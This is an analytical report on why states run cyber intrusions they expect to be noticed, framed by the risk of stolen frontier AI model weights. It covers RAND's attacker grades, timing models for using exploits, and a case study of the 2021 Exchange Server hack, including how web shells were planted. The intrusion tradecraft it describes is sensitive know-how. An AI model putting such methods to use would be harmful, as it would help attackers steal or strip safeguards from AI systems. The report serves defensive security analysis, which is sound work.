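# State cyber operations that accept detection, and the theft of frontier AI weights

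## What does it mean for a state to accept detection?

Governments break into foreign computer networks to steal secrets, sabotage equipment and meddle in politics. Their intelligence services usually try to leave no trace. In a noisy operation, however, the operators move so fast, or against so many victims, that someone is almost bound to notice, and they carry on anyway. The simplest kind is the smash-and-grab, a fast theft with little attempt at concealment, which the thieves plan to finish before the victim can stop them.

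A state accepts detection when it expects somebody to notice the intrusion and goes ahead anyway. Merely risking discovery doesn't count, because every intrusion does that.

### From entry to exfiltration

An intrusion starts well before the break-in, when the attackers collect machines to work from, often other people's computers that they have already hacked. Then they need a way in, such as a stolen password, an email attachment that runs their code, or a flaw in the victim's software. From the first machine they gain further permissions and move to other machines until they reach the data they came for. Finally, they move the data out of the victim's systems, which is called exfiltration.

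Kevin Mandia, then chief executive of the security company FireEye, testified to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (*Disinformation*, 2017) that the Russian hackers he had studied used the victim's own administration tools once they were inside. A defender who missed the entry had little chance of noticing what they did next.

A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers can use and that the vendor has not yet fixed and may not know about. The vendor's fix, called a patch, protects only the machines it is installed on. The patch window for a given system runs from when people other than the flaw's finders learn of it to when the patch is installed. Mandia told the senators that a zero-day's value drops "incredibly fast" from the minute someone uses it. Burning a tool means using an exploit, a foothold or an agent in a way that lets defenders find and disable it. A careful spy most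 wants to avoid burning standing access, which is a foothold kept for repeated use over months or years.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has them, knows the model's basic structure and owns enough chips can run the model. A thief could also remove the safeguards and pass on the modified model, according to *AI Security Priorities*, a 2026 research agenda.

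The usual terms for describing thieves of weights come from RAND (2024), an American research organisation. RAND listed 38 routes to a model's weights, from software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins, and sorted attackers into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each grade includes the capacities of those below it. The grades are defined by resources, and their titles only suggest who might belong in them. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, restates the definitions roughly as follows.

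| Grade | Title | Budget up to | Time | People and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | $1,000 | Several days | Hobbyists with no prepared infrastructure or inside access |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | $10,000 | Several weeks | A capable individual or group with personal equipment |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | $1 million | Several months | About 10 professionals, with major infrastructure or inside access |
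| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | $10 million | About a year | About 100 people with state resources |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | $1 billion | Several years | About 1,000 people, with infrastructure built over decades |

The grades are still in use. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) uses them as one starting point for describing who might misuse AI. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI laboratories, is designed to defend against OC5 and gives the same figures for that grade.

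An OC grade describes an attacker's means but not how much detectable activity the attacker will accept. RAND's experts scored how feasible each attack route is for each grade, but the scores reflect both the ability to attack and the willingness to go ahead given the cost and risk. A low score can therefore mean that an attack is too hard or that few governments would be willing to try it.

### Detection, attribution and punishment

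People often say that a state "got caught" when they could mean any of four events:

- Detection: the victim or a third party notices the intrusion.
- Private attribution: someone reaches a judgement about who did it and keeps it quiet.
- Public attribution: a government or company announces that judgement.
- Punishment: the state, or the people who worked for it, suffer some cost as a result.

Any of these can happen without the next. A victim may find the malware and never learn who put it there. A government may be fairly sure who did it and still stay silent, because naming the responsible party raises legal, policy and political questions as well as technical ones. Lin (2016) makes this point in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, and adds that attackers can't be confident of hiding their identity.

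Public naming also comes in degrees. Mandia (2017), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, conceded that FireEye had linked the hacking group it calls APT28 to the Russian government without "pictures of a building, names of individuals, or a government agency to name". Such an announcement may do the accused very little harm. An indictment goes further, like the 31-count indictment over Chinese hacking that Thomas (2014) mentions in *Comey*. Goldsmith, in *Weaknesses in U.S. Cybersecurity Deterrence Strategy*, argues that complaints and vague threats without concrete retaliation only embolden adversaries. If he is right, a government can treat public attribution as a nuisance and worry only about what follows it.

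*The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) distinguishes clandestine activity, which hides the act, from covert activity, which hides the actor's identity. A state that accepts detection gives up hiding the act but may still hide its identity. APT28's operations in 2016 seem to fit this pattern. Documents stolen from the Democratic National Committee appeared in public, which made the theft obvious. But they were leaked through invented activists such as "Guccifer 2.0", and in Mandia's view these personas probably served to hide who was behind them and keep denial plausible. This effort to avoid attribution was not very successful.

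### Four causes of noise

**Speed or scale.** Operators may accept detection to get something quickly or from many victims at once. They would prefer to stay hidden if that didn't make the operation slower or smaller. The 2021 mass hack of Microsoft Exchange mail servers is a likely example.

A state may accept detection as a **signal**, because it wants the target to notice. In 2016 Shawn Turskey, the executive director of US Cyber Command, said his organisation was looking for tools that could be "definitively traced" to the American military, FedScoop reported. He later called this a deterrence mechanism, according to CyberScoop's *U.S. Cyber Command's weapons will be created by contractors, senior official says*. Officials rarely say openly that a state wants others to recognise its work, though Turskey was describing planned tools and not an operation. A thief has much less reason to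 want to be noticed, because detection adds nothing to the value of a stolen file unless the thief also means to intimidate.

**Indifference.** The operators gain nothing from being noticed but don't bother to avoid it. The best example comes from Mandia's testimony. The Russian state hackers he faced in the late 1990s and early 2000s would "evaporate" as soon as they knew someone was watching. In August 2014, his staff were responding to a breach at a government organisation and reported that the intruders knew about them and kept working. Mandia flew in to see for himself. He also noticed that the hackers had begun to operate at a scale that made them easy to detect.

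This is close to a before-and-after comparison, which makes it unusually valuable, but it has weaknesses. Mandia said the earlier hackers were probably a different group, so he may have been comparing two teams with different habits. His staff only inferred what the intruders knew. He also could not offer a motive (he began the story with "For some reason"), so hackers with orders to finish a job quickly would fit the facts about as well as hackers who didn't care about being detected.

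**Detection may be a mistake**, meaning that the operators tried to stay hidden and failed. Washington Examiner's *FBI Director* reproduces a 2014 exchange on American television in which the FBI's director, James Comey, was asked whether Chinese hackers were that good. He answered "not that good" and compared them to a drunk burglar who knocks over the vase on his way out with the television. The comparison suggests clumsiness, but in the same answer he described their strategy as being "everywhere all the time", which suggests that they accepted being noticed in order to operate at scale.

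Loose wording is only part of the reason for the overlap. Maschmeyer's central claim is that increasing any one of speed, intensity of effects and control tends to reduce the others. Operators in a hurry have less control over the systems they break into. A government that orders a fast operation therefore raises the chance of blunders, whether or not anyone considered that risk.

### Inferring acceptance from conduct

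States do not say when they were willing to be detected, so outsiders have to infer it from what the operators did. This is hard even for people with secret sources. At a March 2017 hearing, shown in CNN's *Live Coverage of the House Intelligence Hearing on Russian Interference* (2017), a congressman suggested to Comey and Admiral Michael Rogers, head of the National Security Agency, that judging a foreign leader's intent is rarely precise. Rogers agreed, but said some cases are much clearer than others. Comey said that forensics alone sometimes gives a good indication, and that at other times it takes human sources and intercepted communications. Security companies normally have only forensics to work from.

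Coverage of the same hearing shows how easily a tentative guess about intent can be reported as a firm one. Comey, the FBI's director, called the Russian operations of 2016 "unusually loud" and said it was almost as if the Russians didn't care that the Americans knew, or as if they wanted to be seen. Washington Examiner's *Russia Will Try Meddling with U.S. Elections Again, Comey Says* quotes both possibilities. C4ISRNET's *NSA, FBI* gives only the wish to be seen as the reason for the loudness. It omits that Comey left the question open, which matters because indifference and signalling are very different policies.

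Four kinds of conduct usually serve as evidence.

Operators who attack more machines after a flaw or foothold is discovered are reacting to discovery, which doesn't show that they had accepted it when they began. They may have decided that what they can still take is worth more than hiding, but by then the tool is losing its value and they have little left to protect. Other groups may also account for some of the increase, and defenders who have just learned what to look for will find more compromised machines even if the rate of attack hasn't changed.

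*Little clean-up.* FireEye's case against APT28 rested partly on traces the hackers left behind, including network addresses, file names, timestamps and pieces of code. Operators may leave such traces because they don't mind being detected, but they may equally be rushed or badly trained, or doubt that anyone could use the traces to identify them.

*Reuse of known tools.* Attacking with software that defenders already recognise can suggest that a group accepts detection. The evidence is stronger when only that group uses the tool, because reusing it also gives up some secrecy about the group's identity. Publicly available code doesn't identify its user, and a group may choose it for other reasons. Mandia, describing APT28's growing use of such code, thought the likely purpose was to save development time and provide plausible deniability.

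*Repetition after being named.* FireEye published its first report on APT28 in 2014. By Mandia's account, the group went on to break into the French broadcaster TV5Monde, the Democratic National Committee and the World Anti-Doping Agency. This is probably the most telling of the four signs, because by then the Russians almost certainly knew that investigators had identified the group. But Mandia also says that APT28 kept changing its tools in response to the exposure. Perhaps its operators had stopped worrying about the group's reputation but were still trying to get each new intrusion past the defenders. And if being named in 2014 had few consequences for Moscow, the repetition shows only that it was willing to accept minor consequences.

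All of these signs describe the conduct of operators. Several signs together, from operators who demonstrably knew they had been seen, make a reasonable case that those operators accepted detection. Showing that the state accepted it requires further evidence, because forensics seldom shows whether a minister or a general weighed the consequences and approved.

### Why states usually stay quiet

Noisy operations are easier to read about than quiet ones, so they seem more common than they are. RAND notes that most advanced state-type intrusions go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

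The most obvious reason to stay hidden is to keep access. Once the victim knows about the intrusion, the remedies are fairly simple. An article in Lawfare lists revoking the passwords, patching the flaws and removing the malware. A spy who reads a ministry's mail for three years learns about decisions that nobody had made when the spying began. War on the Rocks describes the National Security Agency's culture as built around patience, with operations that take months and years. Turskey said that in the intelligence community "you never want to be caught", which he gave as the reason Cyber Command's loud tools were such a departure.

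States also avoid detection to protect their tools. RAND observes that states build capabilities they can use many times, so one more operation costs them far less than developing those capabilities did. That saving disappears if detection makes the tool unusable. Other operations that depend on the same exploit or servers may then fail too, so a noisy theft can disrupt a state's operations against unrelated targets.

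Secrecy also helps a state diplomatically. Maschmeyer, summarising earlier research, names a lower risk of escalation and less damage to reputation as two strategic benefits of secrecy. If nobody notices an intrusion, nobody protests and the victim's government faces no pressure to respond.

Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes that a foreign government would try to steal model weights secretly. Continued access would matter less to a government that needed only one copy, but it would still be risking its tools and its diplomatic relations.

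## How does an attacker trade stealth against gain?

A state that gets caught usually loses the tool it was using. The loss matters more the longer the tool would have kept working. A tool that exploits a flaw nobody else is likely to find could stay useful for years, while one that exploits a flaw the vendor will fix next week is already nearly worthless. Because cyber weapons are short-lived, some strategists once expected states to save them, like any surprise, for the moment of greatest need, while others expected a rush to use them before they expired.

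Axelrod and Iliev, in *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014), built a small mathematical model in which it can be right either to use a cyber tool now or to hold it back, depending on the tool. They adapted it from Axelrod's earlier work on when to spring a surprise, and they compare the problem to running a double agent. It may be worth saving the agent for an important deception, but if the spymaster waits too long, the enemy may discover the agent first.

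### The model

An attacker owns one tool for getting into one target's computers. In each period, say a year, the attacker sees what is at stake and either uses the tool or waits. The model needs six quantities:

- s, the stakes: what using the tool would be worth in the current period. The attacker knows today's stakes and how often each level comes up, but not when it will come up.
- T, the threshold: the lowest stakes at which the attacker will use the tool.
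- G(T): the average gain from a use, given that threshold.
- S, Stealth: the chance that the tool still works next period if the attacker uses it now.
- P, Persistence: the same chance if the attacker leaves it unused.
- w, the discount factor: what a gain of 1 next period is worth today. At w = 0.9, a dollar next year counts as 90 cents now.

Stealth here measures whether the tool remains usable, not whether anyone notices the operation. A victim can detect an intrusion and still be open to the next one. *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* explains that after detecting an attack, the target still has to find the flaw, work out how to recognise the tool, and create and install a patch. Until then, the attacker can use the tool again, sometimes against the same victim. Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that about 30% of disclosed flaws remained unpatched after a month. A noisy operation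 can therefore have fairly high Stealth if the defenders are slow.

The value of the tool, V, is the average of what the attacker gets in periods when the stakes reach the threshold and in periods when they don't:

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV

Pr(s ≥ T) is the chance that the stakes are high enough. If they are, the attacker collects the gain and keeps a tool that has a chance S of working next time. If they aren't, the attacker collects nothing, and the tool survives with chance P. V appears on both sides because a surviving tool presents the same choice again next period. Solving for it gives:

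V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

A rule for today's decision follows from comparing the two options. Using the tool now is worth s + wSV, and waiting is worth wPV. So the attacker should use it now if:

s > w(P − S)V

The right-hand side is the expected loss from using the tool. P − S is how much using the tool raises the risk of losing it, and V is what it would have been worth next time. The attacker should ignore any risk the tool faces even when unused. If P and S are equal, using the tool adds no risk of losing it, so the attacker should take any gain.

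### Rolling a die for the stakes

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate the model with a die. Each year's stakes are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 with equal probability, w is 0.9, and using the tool halves its chance of survival, so S = P/2. They then calculate V for every threshold. These are four of their ten columns, with the best policy for each level of Persistence in bold:

| Threshold | P = 0.1 | P = 0.6 | P = 0.8 | P = 1.0 |
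|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.09 | 1.98 | 2.94 | 5.71 |
| 5 | 1.98 | 3.33 | 4.58 | 7.33 |
| 4 | 2.68 | 4.20 | 5.43 | **7.69** |
| 3 | 3.19 | 4.69 | **5.77** | 7.50 |
| 2 | 3.52 | **4.87** | 5.75 | 7.02 |
| 1 | **3.66** | 4.79 | 5.47 | 6.36 |

In the cell for P = 0.8 and a threshold of 3, stealth is 0.4. Four of the six faces reach the threshold, so the chance of use is 2/3, and the average gain is (3 + 4 + 5 + 6)/4 = 4.5. The numerator is 2/3 × 4.5 = 3. The denominator is (1 − 0.72) + (2/3 × 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.28 + 0.24 = 0.52. The value in the cell is therefore 3/0.52 ≈ 5.77.

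The use-now rule gives the same policy. Using this tool now gives up 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or about 2.08, in future value, so the attacker should wait on a roll of 2 and use it on a 3. Because the decision on a 2 is very close, a threshold of 2 is worth 5.75, almost as much as the 5.77 from a threshold of 3. An attacker who misjudges the threshold by one step often loses little.

As Persistence falls from 1.0 to 0.1, the best threshold drops from 4 to 1. An attacker whose tool will probably stop working by next year should use it immediately, even for a trivial gain.

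In a second table, the paper fixes Persistence at 0.8 and varies Stealth:

| Stealth | Best threshold | Value of the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 4.29 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 5.77 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 7.75 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 12.50 |

More Stealth and more Persistence both make a tool more valuable, but Stealth favours using it sooner and Persistence favours waiting. A tool with high Stealth will probably survive being used, so its owner can use it even for small gains. When Stealth is low, each use is likely to lose the tool, so it is better to wait for a large gain. Low Persistence favours early use because the tool is unlikely to last long even if unused.

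The tables leave out the case that matters most for noisy operations, in which using the tool is certain to destroy it (S = 0). If the tool would otherwise last indefinitely (P = 1), the formula gives a best threshold of 5, so the attacker should wait for a 5 or a 6. If the tool would probably stop working even if unused (P = 0.1), the best threshold is 1, so the attacker should use it however small the gain, even though the operation is just as noisy.

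The attacker's best threshold also depends on how widely the stakes vary. In international politics the biggest events are far bigger than ordinary ones, so Axelrod and Iliev also consider a die with faces 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With P = 0.8 and S = 0.4, the attacker should now wait for the fourth-lowest face, 8, or higher, whereas with the ordinary die the third-lowest was enough. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what they see in quiet years, since an attacker may be holding its best tools for a rare event. Criminals who sell stolen card numbers face roughly constant stakes, so their best policy is to use a tool as soon and for as long as possible.

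### Fitting the model to real cases

None of the paper's four case studies puts numbers into the formula. The main example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. It relied on four zero-days, which Axelrod and Iliev take as a sign of low Persistence. Its designers hid it well enough to escape detection for 17 months. Low Persistence, high Stealth and high stakes all favour early use, and Stuxnet was apparently used early.

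The claim of low Persistence is weaker than it looks, however. In the paper's own benchmark, other people independently rediscovered only about 3–5% of the flaws found in two web browsers over three years. At that rate, a tool that needed four such flaws would have a better than 90% chance of surviving a year. Stuxnet's flaws may have been easier to find than browser flaws, or its designers may have hurried because the stakes were temporarily high.

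Routine Chinese espionage comes closer to noisy theft. It continued even though vigilant targets often discovered it and the stakes at the time were not especially high. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that the Chinese may have expected their tools to expire soon, or that they expected high Stealth against some victims, who took years to notice anything. Both explanations fit, and so would a third, that discovery did China very little harm. The model narrows down what to look for but doesn't show which explanation is true.

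The paper's remaining example of bad timing comes from trade rather than cyber operations. In 2010 China, which controlled 97% of the world's exports of rare-earth minerals, halted them during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. Japan released him within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, so China could not use the same threat again. The threat was a resource with high Persistence and very low Stealth, and according to the paper, China should have kept it for something more important.

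The model also implies that a busy market in zero-days makes states less patient. When more people search for flaws, someone else is more likely to find the flaw a state is holding and sell it to the target. This lowers the flaw's persistence, which lowers the threshold for using it. The low rediscovery rate in browsers suggests that this effect was still small for at least some software when the paper appeared.

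### What the model leaves out

**Punishment** has no separate term in the model. Axelrod and Iliev say that the estimate of gains and losses should include political damage to the attacker, but they don't show how this would change the threshold. The simplest fix is to let C be the expected loss from punishment each time the attacker uses the tool. The attacker should then use it only if s > C + w(P − S)V, with V recalculated to include C. A state that expects no consequences can set C near zero, but it still has to account for losing the tool.

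The model also gives each tool a single level of Stealth, but real operators can often use the same flaw quietly on a few machines or noisily on thousands. If the model is extended to include both methods, the noisy one is better when its extra gain exceeds w(S_quiet − S_noisy)V plus any extra punishment. In the die example, with V held at 5.77, suppose quiet use has Stealth of 0.4 and noisy use has none. The noisy method must then bring in about 2.1 more than the quiet one. If a patch is about to make the tool useless whatever the attacker does, both Stealth values fall towards zero, and so does the required extra gain. This may be one reason exploitation surges around the release of a patch.

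The model represents rivals who hold the same flaw only through a fixed value of P. In reality, each rival may hurry to use the flaw because it expects the others to do the same, which shortens the tool's life. The paper leaves this interaction to future research.

An attacker may also want to be seen. In the model, the only effect that use can have on the tool is its possible loss, so any benefit from being seen has to be counted in the stakes. Axelrod and Iliev do something like this informally when they suggest that Iran rushed its 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco to show that it was not passive.

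The model also assumes that the attacker cannot predict the next period's stakes from the current period's. That is tolerable when a period lasts a year, but in a theft that takes a few days, tomorrow's stakes will usually resemble today's. The paper acknowledges that the assumption is less suitable for very short intervals.

### Deploy now or never

Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, object that stakes are too vaguely defined to be useful, since every situation looks high-stakes in a polarised political environment. They call the threshold "immeasurable". They also complain that the model ignores later losses, such as the diplomatic harm after Germany learned that Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone had been bugged. They argue that leaving out such losses may encourage governments to use cyber weapons early and often.

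The complaint about measurement is fair, but it applies more to the stakes than to the threshold. The attacker chooses the threshold, whereas nobody can look up how often a crisis with stakes of 6 will occur.

Their alternative drops the threshold and asks directly for the best time to deploy, τ:

V(τ) = (Pw)^τ × G(τ) + Σ w^t × [E[G(t)] × S^(t−τ) + E[L(t)] × (1 − S^(t−τ))], summed over all t > τ

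G(t) is the gain at time t, L(t) is the loss, a negative number, and E is the expected value. The first term is the gain at deployment, reduced by the chance that the tool expires while the attacker waits. After deployment, the attacker keeps gaining while the tool stays hidden, then takes a loss in every period after it fails.

Paulson and Griffin derive a rule for when gains and losses are constant. Because waiting doesn't improve the attacker's prospects, the attacker should deploy immediately if doing so has positive value after counting the losses, and otherwise never deploy.

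The model's parameters for Chinese espionage are a gain of 5, a loss of 1 per period after discovery, S = 0.5 and w = 0.9. The first gain is 5, later gains add about 4.1, and later losses subtract about 8.2. The total is roughly 0.9, so the attacker should deploy. If the loss per period rises from 1 to 1.2, the total becomes about −0.7 and the attacker should never deploy. In this model, a small increase in lasting punishment can therefore stop an operation. The result depends on the punishment continuing indefinitely, which is a strong assumption because governments often lose interest.

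The paper's formula also seems to contain a mistake. It allows for the chance that the tool expires before deployment in the first gain, but not in everything that follows. Correcting this leaves the now-or-never rule intact for constant gains, but could change the results in the second half of the paper, where the gain rises or falls at random each period.

Paulson and Griffin simulate 10,000 such random paths over ten time steps. When the change at each step is small, the best time to deploy is typically the last step. When the changes are ten times larger, it is usually around the first. They conclude that volatile gains can explain early deployment. But they pick the best moment on each path after seeing the whole path, and a real attacker has to decide without knowing what comes next. In their Stuxnet example, immediate deployment is the best choice less often when volatility is greater.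 This evidence is too weak to justify predicting noisy operations from volatile gains.

The two papers explain the same four cases with different causes, and Paulson and Griffin choose their parameter values by judgement, so we can't use the cases to decide which model is better. Paulson and Griffin's main improvement is to put losses into the equation, where a reader can see how much the result depends on them, but someone must still estimate both the gains and the losses.

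### Why tools have different lifetimes

Persistence and Stealth depend on the tool, the attacker's care, and how quickly the vendor issues a patch and the victim installs it. Flaws in hardware are generally harder to fix than flaws in software, and a trick that fools employees may work for years after a software flaw has been fixed. Even a single flaw may stop working at different times against different targets, because each target installs the patch on its own schedule.

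How much an attacker loses by being detected also depends on its stockpile. The attacker in the Axelrod-Iliev model has one tool, and if it loses that tool, it loses everything it would have gained from it. A government with several other ways into the same target loses much less, and large, rich services can also replace exposed tools. The short life of cyber weapons should therefore favour great powers and make noisy operations less damaging to them. But they also have more to lose if one exposed tool helps defenders find related ones, as RAND's point about shared capabilities implies. Whether a large service is more or less careful than a small one probably depends on how well it keeps its operations separate.

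### Noise as a by-product

In the timing models, the attacker knows how likely the tool is to survive and decides whether the risk is worth taking. Maschmeyer focuses more on where the risk comes from. He describes a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. Speed is the time from starting an operation to producing its effects. Intensity covers both the severity of the effects on each target and the number of targets. Control applies to both the penetrated systems and what happens through them.

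Haste causes mistakes, and scale also raises the risk of detection because more victims might notice. The theory therefore predicts that large operations, like fast ones, will tend to be noisy, and that an attacker who wants both speed and scale will have particularly poor control.

Maschmeyer tested the theory on five Russian operations against Ukraine. The most instructive comparison is between NotPetya and its successor, BadRabbit, two pieces of malware from Sandworm, a hacking group that he attributes to Russian military intelligence. As the theory predicts, BadRabbit gave the hackers more control but less speed and scale. NotPetya spread automatically and took about six months to develop. BadRabbit used largely the same code but took twelve months. The hackers made its encryption reversible and gave up automatic spreading. Instead, visitors to compromised websites installed it themselves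 by clicking on a fake software update. In Ukraine's critical infrastructure, however, the hackers apparently used access they already had, with the fake update as a decoy. BadRabbit hit about 200 targets, caused no significant collateral damage, and shows no sign of having been discovered early.

These were acts of disruption, so they are only weak evidence of how a theft would go. None of the five cases tested the prediction that raising speed alone reduces intensity and control, which is the most useful prediction to test for a smash-and-grab.

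Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, argues that secrecy should be added to the trilemma as a fourth variable, because attackers choose how much of it they need based on their goals, skills and willingness to be detected, among other things. He contrasts the 2021 Exchange hackers, who in his view cared little for secrecy, with the Russian spies behind the SolarWinds intrusion. The Russians gained access to 18,000 organisations but exploited only somewhat more than a hundred, and they gave up speed to stay hidden. An attacker can evidently gain wide access quietly if it is willing to leave most of that access unused.

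In *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, Maschmeyer (2022) replied that attackers must keep their access hidden until they have produced the intended effect. He added that both of Healey's examples are espionage, which his own theory doesn't cover, but he thinks the Exchange hack still shows that greater scale brings a greater risk of discovery.

The disagreement is smaller for theft than it looks. A thief who needs one copy of a file must stay hidden, or at least stay ahead of the defenders, until the copy is out. Maschmeyer's theory helps explain why hurrying makes that harder. Once the copy is out, the thief can choose whether to stay hidden, and Healey is right that any explanation of the thief's behaviour must then include how much they mind being found out.

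## What happened in the 2021 Exchange Server hack?

For about two months, one or more groups used previously unknown flaws in Microsoft's Exchange mail server against selected targets. Then, in the last days of February 2021, hackers began using the same flaws all over the world. Healey's description of the hackers as people who cared little for secrecy fits only this second phase. It is still unclear who started it.

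Exchange Server is software that organisations run on their own machines to handle email. Tsai (2021), in *A New Attack Surface on MS Exchange Part 1*, reported more than 400,000 Exchange servers on the open internet. Anyone who controls one can read the organisation's mail and may be able to reach the rest of its network.

### From bug report to mass hack

In October 2020 DEVCORE, the Taiwanese security consultancy where Tsai works, began looking for flaws in Exchange. According to a timeline by Unit 42 (2021), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, DEVCORE found a way past the server's login on 10 December and named it ProxyLogon. On 30 December it found a second flaw, which let an intruder write files to the server. Together the two flaws let an outsider take control of the server without a password. DEVCORE reported them to Microsoft on 5 January 2021.

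Somebody was already exploiting the first vulnerability. In January 2021 the American security firm Volexity noticed a large amount of data leaving two customers' Exchange servers. It first dated the attacks to 6 January, then changed this to 3 January in an update to its report, *Operation Exchange Marauder* (2021). The attacks may have begun even earlier. DomainTools' *Examining Exchange Exploitation and its Lessons for Defenders* (2021) mentions reports of activity in November 2020, and American prosecutors allege that it began in "late 2020", according to the Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*.

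Microsoft received two more warnings, from the Danish firm Dubex on 27 January and from Volexity on 2 February. Dubex had seen attacks on its clients since 18 January. It told KrebsOnSecurity (2021), the journalist Brian Krebs's news site, that Microsoft "escalated" Dubex's report on 8 February but never confirmed the zero-day before releasing the fix. On 18 February Microsoft told DEVCORE that it planned to release the fix on 9 March, the day of its regular monthly updates.

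Around 26 and 27 February, attackers started scanning the whole internet for Exchange servers and planting backdoors on the ones they could break into. Microsoft told DEVCORE on the 27th that the patches were almost ready, and released them on 2 March, a week early. It blamed Hafnium, its name for a group it described as state-sponsored and operating out of China. Microsoft also called the attacks "limited and targeted", as CRN's *Microsoft Exchange Server Attacked By Chinese Hackers* reported, although the mass scanning had already begun. By 3 March, according to KrebsOnSecurity's timeline, hackers were breaking into thousands more servers every hour, and working attack code was public a week later.

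### What the attackers left behind

The backdoors were web shells, which the Justice Department (2021) defines as pieces of code or scripts that enable remote administration. The intruder uses the flaws once, to save a small script in a folder that the server makes available over the web. Anyone who knows the script's web address and password can then send it commands.

A patch closes the flaw but doesn't delete a web shell that is already on the server. An intruder who expects a fix can therefore break into as many servers as possible, leave a web shell on each, and decide later which victims are worth the effort. Many intruders may have been doing this. In late March, Microsoft's *Analyzing attacks taking advantage of the Exchange Server vulnerabilities* (2021) reported that intruders had taken no second step, such as data theft or ransomware, on many of the compromised systems.

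But web shells are easy to spot if someone looks. Exchange's own services have little reason to create new scripts in these folders, and Microsoft had already told administrators in *Defending Exchange servers under attack* (2020) to treat such files as "highly suspicious". Requests to an unfamiliar address on a mail server also stand out in network traffic. With thousands of victims, someone is bound to look, and what they find can help the other victims. ESET (2021), a security company, watched one unidentified group attack about 650 servers in three days and give its web shell the same name and location every time.

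Most of the web shells that security companies found were versions of China Chopper, a tool that dated from at least 2010. DomainTools found it curious that attackers would use four zero-days to get in and then install something so familiar. One possible reason is that so many groups use China Chopper that finding it gives investigators almost no evidence of who installed it. In Maschmeyer's terms, the tool is good for covert work but poor for clandestine work.

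### How many victims?

The best-known figures count different things. The most specific figure for Hafnium alone is the FBI's, which the Justice Department quoted in July 2025 when announcing a suspect's arrest.

| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| ESET, 10 March 2021 | More than 5,000 servers in over 115 countries | Servers on which ESET's own products flagged web shells |
| KrebsOnSecurity, 5 March 2021 | At least 30,000 US organisations and "hundreds of thousands" worldwide | An estimate of organisations with backdoors installed, by any group |
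| Justice Department, July 2025 | Over 60,000 US entities targeted, more than 12,700 of them successfully | Hafnium's victims only |

ESET's number is a minimum, since the company sees only its customers. The 30,000 figure is an extrapolation that outsiders can't check. Krebs told a reader who asked about it that large internet and hosting providers can see roughly what proportion of the vulnerable machines on their networks is compromised, and that the total comes from adding up what they share with one another.

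The worldwide estimate deserves more suspicion. If there were about 400,000 Exchange servers, even 200,000 victims would mean that attackers had got into half of them within three days of the patch. The often-repeated figure of 250,000 would be more than 60%. This isn't impossible, and Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, tweeted at the time that the true numbers would "dwarf" the reported ones, though he gave no figure of his own.

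If the American figures are both roughly right, Hafnium hacked fewer than half of the US victims and other groups hacked the rest. ESET identified more than ten groups that had probably used the flaws, though not all were known to be state-linked. It described six as known espionage groups, linked one to a cryptocurrency-mining campaign, and couldn't attribute the remaining clusters of activity to anyone.

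### Who made the noise?

The early attackers chose their victims. In *Web shells everywhere*, Winterford (2021) lists infectious disease researchers, law firms and defence contractors among Hafnium's targets, and says the group stole the entire contents of some mail servers. Volexity says the attackers at first kept a low profile by just stealing email, and later began gaining footholds.

Attackers used web shells in both phases, and the main change at the end of February was the number of victims. Microsoft (2021) reported that Hafnium planted web shells after breaking in, and both Dubex and the security company Mandiant had seen web shells in January. *Detection and Response to Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Bromiley, DiGiamo and colleagues, 2021) describes Mandiant's case, in which the intruders also checked what security software the victim was running.

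Three security companies noticed the quiet phase within a month, though they didn't tell the public. A fourth, Trend Micro, published a post on 29 January about web shells arriving through Exchange, but attributed them to a flaw that Microsoft had fixed in 2020.

ESET recorded five groups joining the attacks before Microsoft patched the flaws. The espionage group Tick started on 28 February. Two others, LuckyMouse and Calypso, started on 1 March, as did an unidentified cluster that ESET calls Websiic. The Winnti Group followed a few hours before the patch. The exploit had therefore spread while it was still a zero-day. However, ESET names only a handful of victims per group, far too few to account for a worldwide wave of break-ins, unless most of the groups' victims were not ESET customers. Unit 42 found six different web shell passwords from the same few days, which also suggests several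 teams but doesn't identify them.

Evidence that Hafnium itself became noisy emerged later. In April 2021 the FBI removed hundreds of web shells belonging to "one early hacking group", and the Justice Department has since linked them to Hafnium. The 12,700 American victims attributed to Hafnium are also a very large number for a group that Microsoft had just described as selective. But neither source includes the dates when Hafnium broke into these servers. Most of the intrusions could have come in the surge of attacks before the patch, or after it, when many groups were attacking servers.

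### Why did the rush begin before the fix?

The late February attacks came before there was a patch, so the attackers can't have found the flaws by comparing the patched program with the old version, as attackers often do. There are four other possible explanations, and more than one may be true.

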